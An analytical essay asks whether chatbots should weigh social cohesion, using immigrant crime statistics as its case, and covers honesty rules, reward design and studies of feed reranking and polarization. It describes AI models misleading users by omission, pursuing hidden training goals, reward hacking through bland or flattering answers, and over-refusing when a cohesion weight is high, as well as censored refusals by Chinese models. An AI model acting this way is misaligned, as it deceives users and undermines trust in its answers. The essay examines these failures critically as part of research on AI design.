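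A developer could check for this kind of deception by giving some readers a plain version of the Swedish answer and others a gentler one, then asking both groups whether people born abroad are suspects more often, less often or about as often as others. People who read the gentler version should answer correctly as often as those who read the plain one. If they do worse, the gentler wording has changed what readers learn from the answer as well as its tone.

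### What OpenAI's honesty rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is stricter about misleading than many people are. Its "Do not lie" section prohibits both intentionally false statements and lies of omission, or "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". The misleading answer about Sweden clearly breaks this rule. The American one probably does too, though someone could argue that variation between countries of origin isn't material to a question about immigrants in general.

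OpenAI also forbids white lies. In one of its examples, a user who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model must not assure him that she will, because that would be lying to reduce his anxiety, but OpenAI's approved answer is still kind to him. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't tell a worried Swede that immigrants are no more likely to be crime suspects, even if this would improve his relations with his neighbors.

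But honesty is a default in OpenAI's system, and some people can change it. How easily depends on the type of rule:

| Matter | Level | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and style | Guideline | OpenAI, a company building on the model, or the user, even by a hint |
| Honesty and objectivity | User | The same three, but only by explicit instruction |
| Protecting dangerous or confidential information | Root | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the rules |

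There is usually no problem when a user changes the honesty default, because the user knows about the change. A satirist who asks for made-up economic statistics knows they are made up. But customers may be misled when a company changes the default without telling them. In another of OpenAI's examples, a company tells the model to call itself Fred and to deflect or lie if users ask whether it is based on GPT-4. The model is supposed to comply. OpenAI warns that companies that use its models to mislead people may be violating its usage policies, but it doesn't want the model to police this.

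The same gap could allow a cohesion weight. OpenAI tells models not to pursue goals covertly in ways that affect the content of answers, unless there is disclosure and consent "at the relevant authority level". If a news company told the model to leave out crime figures by country of origin, the company would know about the goal and have consented to it, but its readers might never find out. A secret cohesion weight added during training would be harder to justify, since nobody would have explicitly told the model to withhold anything.

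OpenAI allows one kind of deception that no user can switch off. If an honest answer would reveal dangerous or confidential information, the model may have to pretend not to know it. For these cases OpenAI ranks the possible responses, from best to worst:

1. a good answer
2. a refusal
3. a lie of omission
4. a lie of commission
5. revealing the confidential information

Crime statistics are public, so the exception doesn't cover them. Still, the ranking suggests that OpenAI, unlike Saul, generally considers misleading by omission better than lying outright, and an open refusal more acceptable than either. By that ranking, a model that doesn't give the Swedish figures would do less wrong by declining to answer than by giving three soothing sentences.

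The October 2026 edition seems to leave this structure in place. Mowshowitz reports that users can still override user-level principles explicitly. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI now describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Being truthful about what it does means that a model that softened its answers for social reasons would have to admit it if a user asked. OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed rules on style, and style should now adapt to what people prefer, which leaves room for a gentle tone for the user's sake but not for society's.

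### An older proposal for truthful AI

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard focused on false statements. They distinguished an *honest* AI, which says only what it believes, from a *truthful* one, which says only what is true. They preferred truthfulness as a first target, partly because outsiders can check a statement against the world more easily than against a model's beliefs. They also worried that an honest AI rewarded in training for saying something false might learn to believe it. A model rewarded for soothing answers about crime could, for example, come to believe those answers even when they were false, and so give them honestly.

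No system can be right about everything, so Evans and colleagues proposed that AI should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that an AI system of its time should have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. They wanted to judge systems by what they said and not by the effects of saying it, because tracing the harm from a statement is slow and expensive, and people who have been deceived often don't know it.

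This standard would easily rule out the false claim that immigrants in Sweden are no more likely to be suspects. But it would allow the misleading answer about Sweden if applied one sentence at a time, because every sentence in that answer is true. OpenAI's rule against lying by omission covers that answer but is harder to apply, since someone has to decide which missing facts are material. Evans and colleagues did warn that AI systems would choose among many possible statements according to whatever their makers rewarded, such as making a sale. Social cohesion would be another such criterion, though its purpose is more admirable.

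### The case for honest withholding

Supporters of weighing cohesion can point out that every answer omits most of the relevant facts. The plain answer about Sweden leaves out the types of crime, the trend over time, the children of immigrants and the differences between cities, yet few people would call it dishonest for that reason. A model with room for four facts out of forty has to choose somehow, and supporters don't think it is deceptive to prefer, among equally informative facts, the ones least likely to cause hatred.

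People in respected professions also consider harm when they decide what to say. A doctor may ask a patient how much she wants to know about her chances before giving any numbers. In the United States, the Society of Professional Journalists tells its members to balance the public's need for information against potential harm or discomfort. The German Press Council has a rule even closer to the crime question. It tells newspapers generally not to mention that a suspect belongs to an ethnic or religious minority unless there is a justified public interest, because doing so can encourage prejudice against the whole group. Few people would say that newspapers that follow this rule are lying to their readers.

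These examples show that withholding information can be honest, but they have features that a hidden cohesion weight would lack. The doctor's patient chooses what to hear. The German rule is public, and it covers individual cases, where a suspect's background is often irrelevant. But someone who asks how immigrants' crime rate compares with other people's has made the comparison relevant by asking.

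Medicine has also moved away from withholding diagnoses from patients for their own good. In a 1961 survey by Donald Oken, about 90 percent of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar 1979 survey by Dennis Novack and colleagues at another American hospital, 97 percent of doctors preferred to tell patients.

The more basic reply is that a hidden social aim changes what silence means. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that immigrants in some country have a much higher crime rate than other people. She asks a model that mentions such a gap 90 percent of the time when there is one, and sometimes drops it to save space. The model mentions no gap. The chance that one exists is now

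(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9 percent

She can be fairly confident that there is no gap. Now suppose that a cohesion weight has made the model mention a gap only 20 percent of the time. If it mentions none, the chance that one exists is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44 percent

The two models may give exactly the same answer, but a user who doesn't know that one of them weighs cohesion will be about 91 percent sure that there is no gap, when she should be only 56 percent sure. Users of that model will keep making the same mistake, because it will keep omitting facts that would have made them more suspicious of immigrants. A model that selects facts by relevance will sometimes omit those facts and sometimes omit ones that would have made users less suspicious.

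This reply doesn't apply to tone, or to a choice between facts that are equally informative about the user's question. So the supporters' argument justifies more than strict opponents allow, but it doesn't justify leaving out the fact that answers the question.

### Candor and trust

Supporters might accept some loss of honesty if it made society more trusting, but research on vaccines suggests that less honesty can reduce trust. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues compared open messages about vaccines with vague, reassuring ones. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, the experiments involved more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes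 it harder to pick out favorable results.

Messages that were open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance reduced trust and led more people to endorse conspiracy theories, without making people more willing to be vaccinated.

False certainty can also backfire when people later learn more. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. Some saw a confident version and others one that admitted uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information. The confident announcement led to a larger fall in people's intention to get vaccinated, by about a third of a standard deviation, and a larger loss of trust in the government. Someone who reads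 the misleading answer about Sweden and then comes across the official figures is in a similar position.

Candor may matter most to the people whom weighing cohesion is meant to calm. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an April 2021 trial in which UK adults rated either a message that promoted COVID-19 vaccines or one that gave a balanced account of the evidence. Overall, people found the balanced message no less trustworthy than the promotional one, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A second experiment, on nuclear power, had similar results.

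A survey of people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines gives a possible reason. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 265 of 763 respondents said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265, about 61 percent felt that key information was missing, and about 91 percent blamed messages they couldn't understand. People aren't always right about why they hold their opinions, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments.

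None of this research concerned chatbots or immigration, and the comparison is limited because the risks fall on different people. A person who hears about a vaccine's side effects bears the risk herself and benefits from being able to trust her health authority. When a model openly gives the Swedish crime figures, its users benefit from being able to trust it, but any increase in hostility falls on immigrants. Petersen and colleagues also found that openness lowered acceptance of the vaccine. Candor about crime might likewise make some readers colder towards immigrants, at least in the short run, while making them trust the model more.

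Concealing facts is also risky because users may notice. In the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, people rated a chatbot with secret persuasive instructions as more biased, even though it rarely followed them. If users thought chatbots hid facts about immigrants, they might also stop believing reassuring facts, such as immigrants' low incarceration rate in the United States.

### Would disclosure remove the deception?

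A developer could try to solve the problem by telling people about the cohesion weight. Suppose the user in the earlier example learns that when there is a crime gap, the model mentions it only 20 percent of the time. If the answer doesn't mention a gap, she now correctly puts the chance of one at 44 percent. The model no longer deceives her, but she learns almost nothing from its answer.

This could hurt the people the weight was supposed to protect. In a country where immigrants have no higher crime rate, users of the ordinary model would put the chance of a gap at 9 percent. Users who knew about the cohesion weight would put it at 44 percent, because they couldn't tell whether the model had found no gap or was leaving one out to protect cohesion. The model could avoid this by saying when there is no gap, but users would soon learn to infer a gap whenever it didn't say so.

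In 2016 the *Sächsische Zeitung*, a newspaper in Dresden, Germany, began stating the nationality of every crime suspect it reported on, German or foreign, to try to reduce prejudice. Its editors had concluded that omitting nationality encouraged rumors, since many readers assumed that a suspect whose nationality wasn't given was foreign.

How well disclosure works also depends on where the developer puts it. A general notice in the model specification or the app is probably enough when weighing cohesion affects only the tone of an answer, but users can't tell from it which answers have been changed.

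A model that leaves information out for the sake of cohesion needs to say so in its answer. It could give the overall American figure and then add, "Rates also differ by country of origin. I've left those figures out because they often lead people to blame whole nationalities, but I can give them to you." The user then knows what is missing and can ask for it. The model also has to give the real reason. If it cited small sample sizes when it had been trained to leave the figures out because they cause hostility, it would be lying about why it omitted them.

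Telling the user that something has been left out works for a secondary detail, but not for the main finding. If a Swede asks whether immigrants commit more crime, a model that openly leaves out the 2.5-fold difference is refusing to answer, and he would probably guess why.

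## Whether a model can be trained for cohesion

A developer who wanted a model to weigh social cohesion would have to turn that aim into something training can reward. She could add a predicted cohesion score to the reward, add the score but reject any answer below a set standard of accuracy, or write a rule about how answers should read and leave their social effects out of training. Developers already know how to build all three. Finding a score that reflects how people actually get along is much harder, and the best evidence on that comes from systems that rank social media posts.

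### A weighted reward

The simplest design adds two scores together:

*R* = *H* + *λC*

*H* is how helpful an answer is, *C* is its predicted effect on social cohesion, and *λ* (lambda) is the cohesion weight. This restates the earlier tax on social damage as a reward for good effects instead of a penalty for bad ones.

Suppose a model writes two answers to the question about immigrants and crime in the United States. Answer A gives all the incarceration figures bluntly, including the differences between countries of origin, and scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.30 for cohesion. Answer B leaves the differences out, and scores 0.70 and 0.60. (All the scores in these examples are invented.) Training prefers B when

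0.70 + 0.60*λ* > 0.80 + 0.30*λ*

which means when *λ* is more than 1/3. If *λ* is 0.2, A wins by 0.86 to 0.82. If *λ* is 0.5, B wins by 1.00 to 0.95.

The result depends heavily on *C*, which is only a prediction. When *λ* is 0.5, B leads by 0.05 and each point of error in *C* changes the reward by half a point, so overrating B's cohesion by more than 0.10 picks the wrong answer. If B's true cohesion score is 0.48, its reward should be 0.94, and A should have been chosen. Raising *λ* to 1 makes this choice safer, because only an error of more than 0.20 would reverse it. But errors in *C* would also count for twice as much against helpfulness in every other choice.

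Training makes these errors worse because it favors answers with high scores. Suppose a model writes 16 answers that are equally good for cohesion, and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The scorer will usually have overrated the answer with the highest score, by about 0.18 on average.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that combines scores on a written rubric, weighting each by its own coefficient. The researchers changed the coefficients for qualities such as political lean and sycophancy, used the modified reward model to pick an answer to each question from a pool of candidates, and trained language models on those answers. A developer could add a cohesion score in the same way. However, cohesion depends on what happens to the people who read an answer, whereas a grader can look for political lean in the answer itself.

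### A floor under accuracy

A developer can limit the damage by rejecting every answer below a minimum accuracy, however well it scores otherwise. The table adds an accuracy score and a gentler version of answer A.

| Answer | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Cohesion | Reward if *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all the figures, stated bluntly | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| B: no differences between countries of origin | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
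| Gentler version of A, with all the figures | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

Without a floor, B ranks first, but a floor of 0.85 rules it out and the gentler version of A ranks first instead. In this example, the cohesion weight can then change only the answer's tone.

This works only if the accuracy score counts omissions, since every sentence in B may be true.

A fixed accuracy floor also lets the model become less accurate in exchange for cohesion. If its answers normally score 0.90 and the floor is 0.85, training will favor less accurate answers whenever they gain enough cohesion. It would be safer to require each answer to be at least as accurate as the one the model would have given without a cohesion weight.

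### A written rule

The developer could also give graders a rule about the text instead of having them predict its social effects. The rule might be, "Don't sneer at people on either side, and include important caveats whichever group they favor." Training would still turn the rule into scores, but the scores would measure the text rather than its readers' feelings. Anyone could compare an answer with the rule and argue about whether the model had followed it, which isn't possible with a predicted cohesion score of 0.60.

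Graders would sometimes disagree about what counts as a sneer, as they do about other principles. A more serious problem is that the rule might not improve cohesion. In Hruschka and Appel's experiment, a chatbot that acknowledged people's views but asked no questions left them no warmer towards their opponents. A developer who trained a model to be courteous in that way could wrongly believe she was improving cohesion.

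She could find out by testing the finished model on people and keeping the results out of its reward. The test would then be more trustworthy, because the model would not have been trained to score well on it.

### Where a cohesion score could come from

The most direct way to set a weighted reward would be to have people talk to the model, measure how warmly they feel towards the other side, and reward whatever made them warmer. Stray objects to penalizing every shift in people's votes, because the penalty ignores the reason for the shift. He compares this to a known problem in robotics, where a robot that loses points for any change to its surroundings will also try to stop people from changing them. A reward for warmth would also ignore the reason for the change, so a model would earn the same credit for explaining the Swedish crime figures courteously as for hiding them, if both left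 people equally warm.

Another method is to predict whether people who usually disagree would both approve of an answer. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose this for Community Notes, a system on X that lets users add context to misleading posts. X shows a note only if people who have tended to disagree in the past both find it helpful. To work this out, its algorithm splits each rating into parts:

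rating = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* · *fₙ*

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *iᵤ* is how generous the rater is, and *fᵤ* · *fₙ* is how well the note's slant matches the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, *iₙ*, is the note's score.

Suppose 80 percent of the people who rate two notes are on the left. Left-wing raters give a partisan note 0.9 and right-wing raters give it 0.1, so its average is 0.74. Everyone gives a fairer note 0.7. A simple average would favor the partisan note. The algorithm would put most of that note's support down to its slant and give it a score of about 0.5, so the fairer note would win. (This assumes that *μ* and *iᵤ* are zero.)

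Li and colleagues want to train a reward model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft note. They would then calculate *iₙ* from the predictions and train another model to write notes that score highly. This is close to a cohesion reward for a model that writes, but like maximum equal approval, it rewards approval rather than better relations between people.

### Turning survey questions into a scoring model

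The other approach is to score the text for hostility. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, did this for social media feeds. A *societal objective function* is a goal for an algorithm that researchers derive from an established social science measure. They used eight attitudes that political scientists measure in surveys:

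- partisan animosity, which is dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices, such as rejecting an election result
- support for violence against the other party
- support for candidates who break democratic rules
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to have close friends in the other party
- biased judgment of political facts

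The surveys measure what a person thinks, so Jia and colleagues adapted them to measure how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers. They wrote detailed instructions for rating a post from 1 to 3 on each attitude, which gives a total between 8 and 24. Two of the researchers then rated 405 political Facebook posts, and their ratings agreed closely.

Before automating anything, they tested whether the ratings were useful. They showed 1,380 Democrats and Republicans either one of six 60-post feeds or no feed. Afterwards, people rated the other party on a feeling thermometer, which the researchers reversed so that 100 meant the most animosity. The table compares some of the results with those from a feed that put the most popular posts first, as social media companies often do.

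| Feed | Difference in animosity |
|---|---|
| Hostile posts at the bottom | −5.0 points |
| Hostile posts replaced with pro-democratic ones | −4.5 points |
| Hostile posts hidden behind a warning | −3.2 points (uncertain) |
| Equal balance of liberal and conservative posts | −1.0 points (uncertain) |
| Chronological order | −4.8 points |
| No feed | −8.1 points |

The researchers then gave GPT-4 the same instructions, and its total scores correlated with theirs at 0.75. In a second experiment, with 558 people, a feed that used GPT-4's scores to put hostile posts at the bottom reduced animosity by 5.5 points.

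The method worked, but a chronological feed did about as well without any scoring. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from no longer putting popular posts first. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to stop training it to win users' approval, which opponents of a cohesion weight already recommend. The effects appeared mainly among people with weak party loyalties, and none of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices.

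GPT-4 was worst at recognizing support for undemocratic practices, some of the most dangerous content, where it agreed with the researchers no better than chance. Such posts were very rare, which makes them hard to score, but the instructions were also flawed. A post with partisan name-calling or emotional language got a 2 even if it supported nothing undemocratic. To get a 3, it had to support an undemocratic practice and also contain both name-calling and emotion. None of the ratings covered a calm, polite post in favor of ignoring an election result.

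### A field experiment on X

Those feeds were artificial and contained only political posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on people's own X feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds without X's help. A language model scored each political post on the same eight attitudes, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

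The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. Then, for a week, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added hostile posts to others'. Two control groups kept their ordinary feeds. The study's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group (margin of error 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization. They found no clear difference in the effects between Democrats and Republicans.

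People shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using X, but not in the survey afterwards. They spent about as much time on the site as their control group and liked and reposted posts at similar rates. Across the whole experiment, 74 percent of people said the extension had no effect on their experience.

This is good evidence that reducing hostile content can make people feel warmer towards opponents in ordinary life. The Meta experiments found no such effect when they changed the order of the whole feed or cut content from like-minded sources, perhaps because neither change targeted hostile posts. But both margins of error in the study by Piccardi and colleagues nearly include zero. They took their last measurements the day after the experiment ended, so the study doesn't show whether the effects lasted, and they recruited only people who already saw a fair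 amount of politics on X.

### When less animosity doesn't protect democracy

Both feed experiments judged success mainly by how people felt about the other party. Many people want to reduce that animosity because they think it threatens democracy, so a developer might expect a model that reduced it to strengthen democracy too. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and a large team, 2024) tested this expectation by comparing 25 treatments in a single experiment on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. The team invited ideas from researchers and campaigners and chose the treatments from the 252 it received. Most were short videos, articles or exercises.

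The team measured the same eight attitudes and checked whether the treatments that reduced animosity most also reduced the others most. A correlation of 1 would mean the effects matched perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Attitude | Treatments that reduced it (of 25) | Correlation with effect on animosity |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 23 | – |
| Distrust of people in general | 11 | 0.73 |
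| Unwillingness to have friends in the other party | 12 | 0.71 |
| Opposition to cooperation between parties | 6 | 0.60 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 6 | 0.56 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 6 | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | 5 | −0.02 |

Experts had forecast correlations of about 0.5 for both undemocratic practices and violence. With only 25 treatments, the true correlation for undemocratic practices could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6, so that result does not rule out the forecast. The result for violence is harder to reconcile with the forecast.

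Some treatments reduced animosity but increased support for undemocratic practices. One told people that the news media profit from division and that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" that is tired of it. This reduced animosity by 10.2 points, the second-largest effect in the study. Two other treatments had both effects, including one that asked people to write about someone they liked in the other party. A training process that rewarded lower animosity would have favored the "exhausted majority" message over all but one of the other treatments.

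The treatment that most reduced support for undemocratic practices, by 5.8 points, corrected a factual mistake. People estimated how many of the other party's supporters favored undemocratic actions, then saw survey data with a much lower figure. Another effective treatment showed scenes from countries where democracy had collapsed, but it increased support for violence, mainly among the most conservative Republicans.

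Whether animosity is a good measure therefore depends on the goal. The study is fairly encouraging for social cohesion, because treatments that reduced animosity also tended to increase trust and openness to cooperation. They tended to reduce support for undemocratic candidates too. But a developer who mainly wanted to prevent political violence would have little reason to train on animosity.

Two weeks later, the effects on animosity had also shrunk to about a third of their original size, and those on support for undemocratic practices had almost disappeared. Voelkel and colleagues think lasting change probably needs repeated exposure, and suggest social media feeds as one way to provide it. A chatbot that people use every day could be another, though the eight-week basic income experiment found no sign that small influences add up.

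### What a model might learn instead

A model in training learns whatever raises its score, including behavior the developer never intended. El and Zou found this when they trained models to win over an audience. A cohesion score could go wrong in several ways.

The mildest risk is blandness. Li and colleagues warn that models trained on predicted approval may settle into an "optimally inoffensive" style. Asked about immigrants and crime, such a model might say that crime has many causes and that every community is different. Nobody would object to that answer or learn anything from it. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or framing. For a chatbot, giving vague answers a low score for helpfulness would probably be more useful.

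If the cohesion weight, *λ*, is large, the model may refuse to answer. Suppose a refusal scores 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.70 for cohesion. It scores higher overall than answer A, on the American figures, only if *λ* is more than 1.5. An honest answer about Sweden might be just as helpful as answer A but score only 0.10 for cohesion, and the refusal would then score higher once *λ* passed 1. The model would start refusing where the facts were least comfortable, and users might well notice the pattern. A floor on accuracy may not prevent this, because a refusal makes no false claims. The developer would also need a floor on helpfulness. Phan and colleagues used one in their consistency training, giving an unhelpful answer no reward however balanced it was.

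If graders score answers by how respected a reader would feel, the model could learn to flatter. It could tell a man who fears immigrants that his fear is justified, and tell his neighbor that she is right to be appalled by him. Both would feel respected but would probably become more divided. To catch this, graders would have to compare what the model tells people on opposite sides, or ask how the neighbor would react to what the model told the man.

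A model can also learn what its grader fails to catch. Jia and colleagues instructed their grader to look for name-calling, emotion and exaggeration. A model trained with that grader might write, "It is understandable that people with less education worry about immigrants." The sentence is calm and names no party, so it could score well, but many people who worry about immigrants would find it insulting. A grader that penalized emotion might also mark down an immigrant's honest account of being attacked.

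The most worrying failure is inaccuracy. Li and colleagues warn that models trained to get high ratings may learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong, a problem they call "helpfulness hacking". They think the danger could grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. One remedy they suggest is to have one AI system criticize a note and another defend it, so that human raters can see its weaknesses before rating it.

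### From ranking posts to writing answers

The feed experiments support training a chatbot for cohesion less than they seem to. One reason is that feeds contain far more hostility. People in the X experiment viewed an average of 158 posts a day, and about 10.6 percent of the posts were hostile before the researchers changed anything, which comes to

158 × 0.106 ≈ 17 hostile posts a day

Removing nine-tenths of them for a week made people about 2 points warmer. A typical chatbot user might ask about immigration once or twice a year, and the answer is unlikely to be hostile. A cohesion weight would have much less to remove, so its effect would probably be smaller.

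Mistakes also matter more when a model writes an answer than when it reranks a feed. In Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*, Jia says the researchers "didn't remove anything" from people's feeds, partly because of concerns about censorship. Users could still scroll down to a post that the scoring model had misjudged. But if a chatbot wrongly leaves out a crime figure, the user can't find it anywhere in the answer. A chatbot could come closest to reranking by changing the order of the points in an answer while keeping all of them, which is also one of the milder ways to weigh cohesion.

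The posts in the experiment were also written before anyone scored them, so the people who wrote them could not adapt to the scoring model, whereas training repeatedly adjusts a model to raise its score. GPT-4's agreement with human raters was measured on ordinary Facebook posts, and it could be much lower on answers from a model trained to score well. A developer would have to keep checking the scorer against new human ratings of the trained model's answers.

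Community Notes has a safeguard that a chatbot lacks. Under the proposal by Li and colleagues, people with different views would still rate each note before X showed it widely, and could stop a misleading one. A chatbot's answer goes to one user without that review. Raters could check a sample of answers later, but only after users had read them.

The research method transfers to chatbots better than the results do. Jia and colleagues started with a measure that social scientists had already tested, had people apply it by hand, and checked that doing so changed readers' feelings before they let a model do the scoring. They advise companies to follow the same order. A chatbot developer could have people rewrite a few hundred answers to be less hostile without dropping any facts, then test whether readers felt differently about their opponents and still got the facts right. If the rewritten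 answers made no difference, there would be little point in training a model to imitate them.

The feed results apply more directly when a chatbot chooses what people read. If a user asks for today's news about immigration, the model has to pick a few articles out of hundreds and order them, much as a feed does. It could put a measured report above an equally accurate one full of insults and still link to both. As people get more of their news this way, more of a cohesion weight's effect may come from how the model ranks articles.

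## Who would decide what counts as cohesion

To train a model for cohesion, someone has to write the rule or choose the measure. A developer who wants a model to rank calm articles about immigration above hostile ones has to decide what counts as hostile, and whether an angry article by an immigrant does. Even supporters of weighing cohesion therefore have to say who should make such decisions, and what would stop that person from using them to protect an unjust arrangement.

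### Peace without justice

In April 1963 Martin Luther King Jr. was in jail for leading demonstrations against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. A group of white clergymen had called the demonstrations "unwise and untimely". In his reply, *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), King complained of white moderates who preferred a "negative peace", without tension, to a "positive peace", with justice. He wrote that the protesters had brought existing tension into the open, where people could deal with it. Birmingham's merchants had earlier promised to take down humiliating racial signs. A few came down briefly and then returned, and King concluded that the city would negotiate only in a crisis.

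A chatbot trained to weigh cohesion would have served Birmingham badly in 1963. Suppose a white resident had asked it whether the demonstrations were justified. An answer that described the unsolved bombings of black families' homes would have angered some readers and made others defensive, while one that advised patience would have upset fewer people. Most Americans disliked such protests at the time, so a model trained to please the public would have learned to advise against marching. In a Gallup poll that summer, 60 percent of those who had heard of the planned March on Washington viewed it unfavorably, and 23 percent favorably.

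Careful measurement might not prevent this mistake, because the benefits of a protest can take years to arrive. Suppose a campaign makes two groups 5 points colder towards each other for three years, but the reforms it wins then make them 10 points warmer for twenty years, both compared with no campaign. A one-year trial would detect only the initial cooling.

Supporters can reply that a quiet, segregated city isn't cohesive. The Australian index, for example, includes economic fairness and experience of discrimination, so a city like Birmingham should score badly on those parts even if it is calm. This is a good reply, but it makes the aim harder to agree on. To score an answer about deportation, a grader would need a view of what immigrants are owed, and people disagree about that far more than about whether neighbors should be polite.

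The political theorist Chantal Mouffe makes a more general objection. King wanted tension because it would lead to negotiation and, he hoped, to brotherhood, whereas Mouffe thinks a healthy democracy always needs open conflict. In her view, people hold values that no argument can reconcile, so any consensus leaves somebody out. People whose views are missing from ordinary politics may then turn to religious or ethnic extremism. If she is right, a model that steered everyone towards a compromise on immigration could make politics more dangerous.

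### Less hostility without less disagreement

Supporters can answer both objections by aiming only to reduce hostility, leaving disagreement alone. Mouffe's own theory supports this. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she contrasts an enemy, whom people want to destroy, with an adversary, whose ideas they fight but whose right to defend them they accept. She wants democracies to turn enemies into adversaries. King also rejected hatred, and wanted people who broke unjust laws to do so openly, out of love, and to accept their punishment.

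The aim is only useful if a grader can tell hostility from disagreement. A protest movement is a hard test, because protesters accuse other people of doing wrong. Here are four invented statements about a city where police have beaten marchers:

1. "The police beat peaceful marchers, and the mayor has done nothing about it."
2. "The mayor's supporters are animals."
3. "Everyone should calm down and give the mayor more time."
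4. "The mayor's supporters care more about quiet streets than about justice."

The first two are easy to judge. "The police beat peaceful marchers" is a serious accusation that people can check and answer, unlike an insult that calls people animals. The call for calm isn't hostile, but it takes the mayor's side, so a grader who rewarded its gentleness would be reducing disagreement. The accusation about quiet streets could be contempt or fair criticism. King said almost the same of white moderates, whom he called more devoted to "order" than to justice, so a grader who rejected that sentence would also have to reject a central claim of his "Letter from Birmingham Jail."

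Existing scoring methods could easily misjudge what counts as cohesion. Under the instructions that Jia and colleagues wrote for rating Facebook posts, emotional language lowered a post's score. Martin Luther King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail" describes lynchings, police violence and his six-year-old daughter crying because an amusement park was closed to black children. A grader following such instructions might penalize that passage and give full marks to a calm request that black Americans wait.

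A written rule could work better if it applied only to the text and not to readers' reactions. A grader could check whether a statement attacks people for what they are, denies their right to take part in politics, or encourages violence. Only the sentence about animals clearly fails this test. A score based on readers' feelings couldn't distinguish that sentence from the report of the beatings, which would probably also make the mayor's supporters colder towards the marchers.

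Such a score would also give the most influence to the least tolerant readers. The clergymen had condemned the demonstrations for provoking violence, and King compared this to blaming a robbed man for the robbery because he had money. Lowering the score of a truthful answer about immigrants because it enrages some readers makes the same mistake, and the angrier they are, the more the model will avoid the subject.

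Even with a good rule, graders would probably disagree about sentences like the one about quiet streets, and their politics might predict their grades. A developer could test for this before training a model. She could collect statements of similar severity from immigrants marching against deportations and from residents marching against a new refugee shelter, then have supporters of each march grade all the statements. If each group passed its own side's statements and failed the other's, the rule would not be ready to use.

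### What governments require

Some governments have already told AI companies which social effects to care about. The table gives the main wording of three sets of rules, with the Chinese one in translation.

| Rules | Main wording | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Providers must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and not produce content "undermining national unity and social stability" | In force since August 2023 |
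| US executive order on AI bought by federal agencies | Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" | Signed in July 2025, with guidance for agencies since December 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large platforms and search engines must assess "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" | In force, but applies to ChatGPT only from January 2027 |

### China

China's rules come closest to requiring AI systems to weigh social cohesion. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. The clause that protects social stability also bans ethnic hatred, which many democracies restrict too, and harm to the nation's image, which can include almost any criticism of the government. To measure compliance, a national standard that took effect in November 2025 requires companies to keep a list of questions that a model should refuse and another of questions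 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first list and at most 5 percent of the second.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused to answer about a third of them, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3 percent. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The error may have been unintentional, since China's censored internet contains little about him for a model to learn from.

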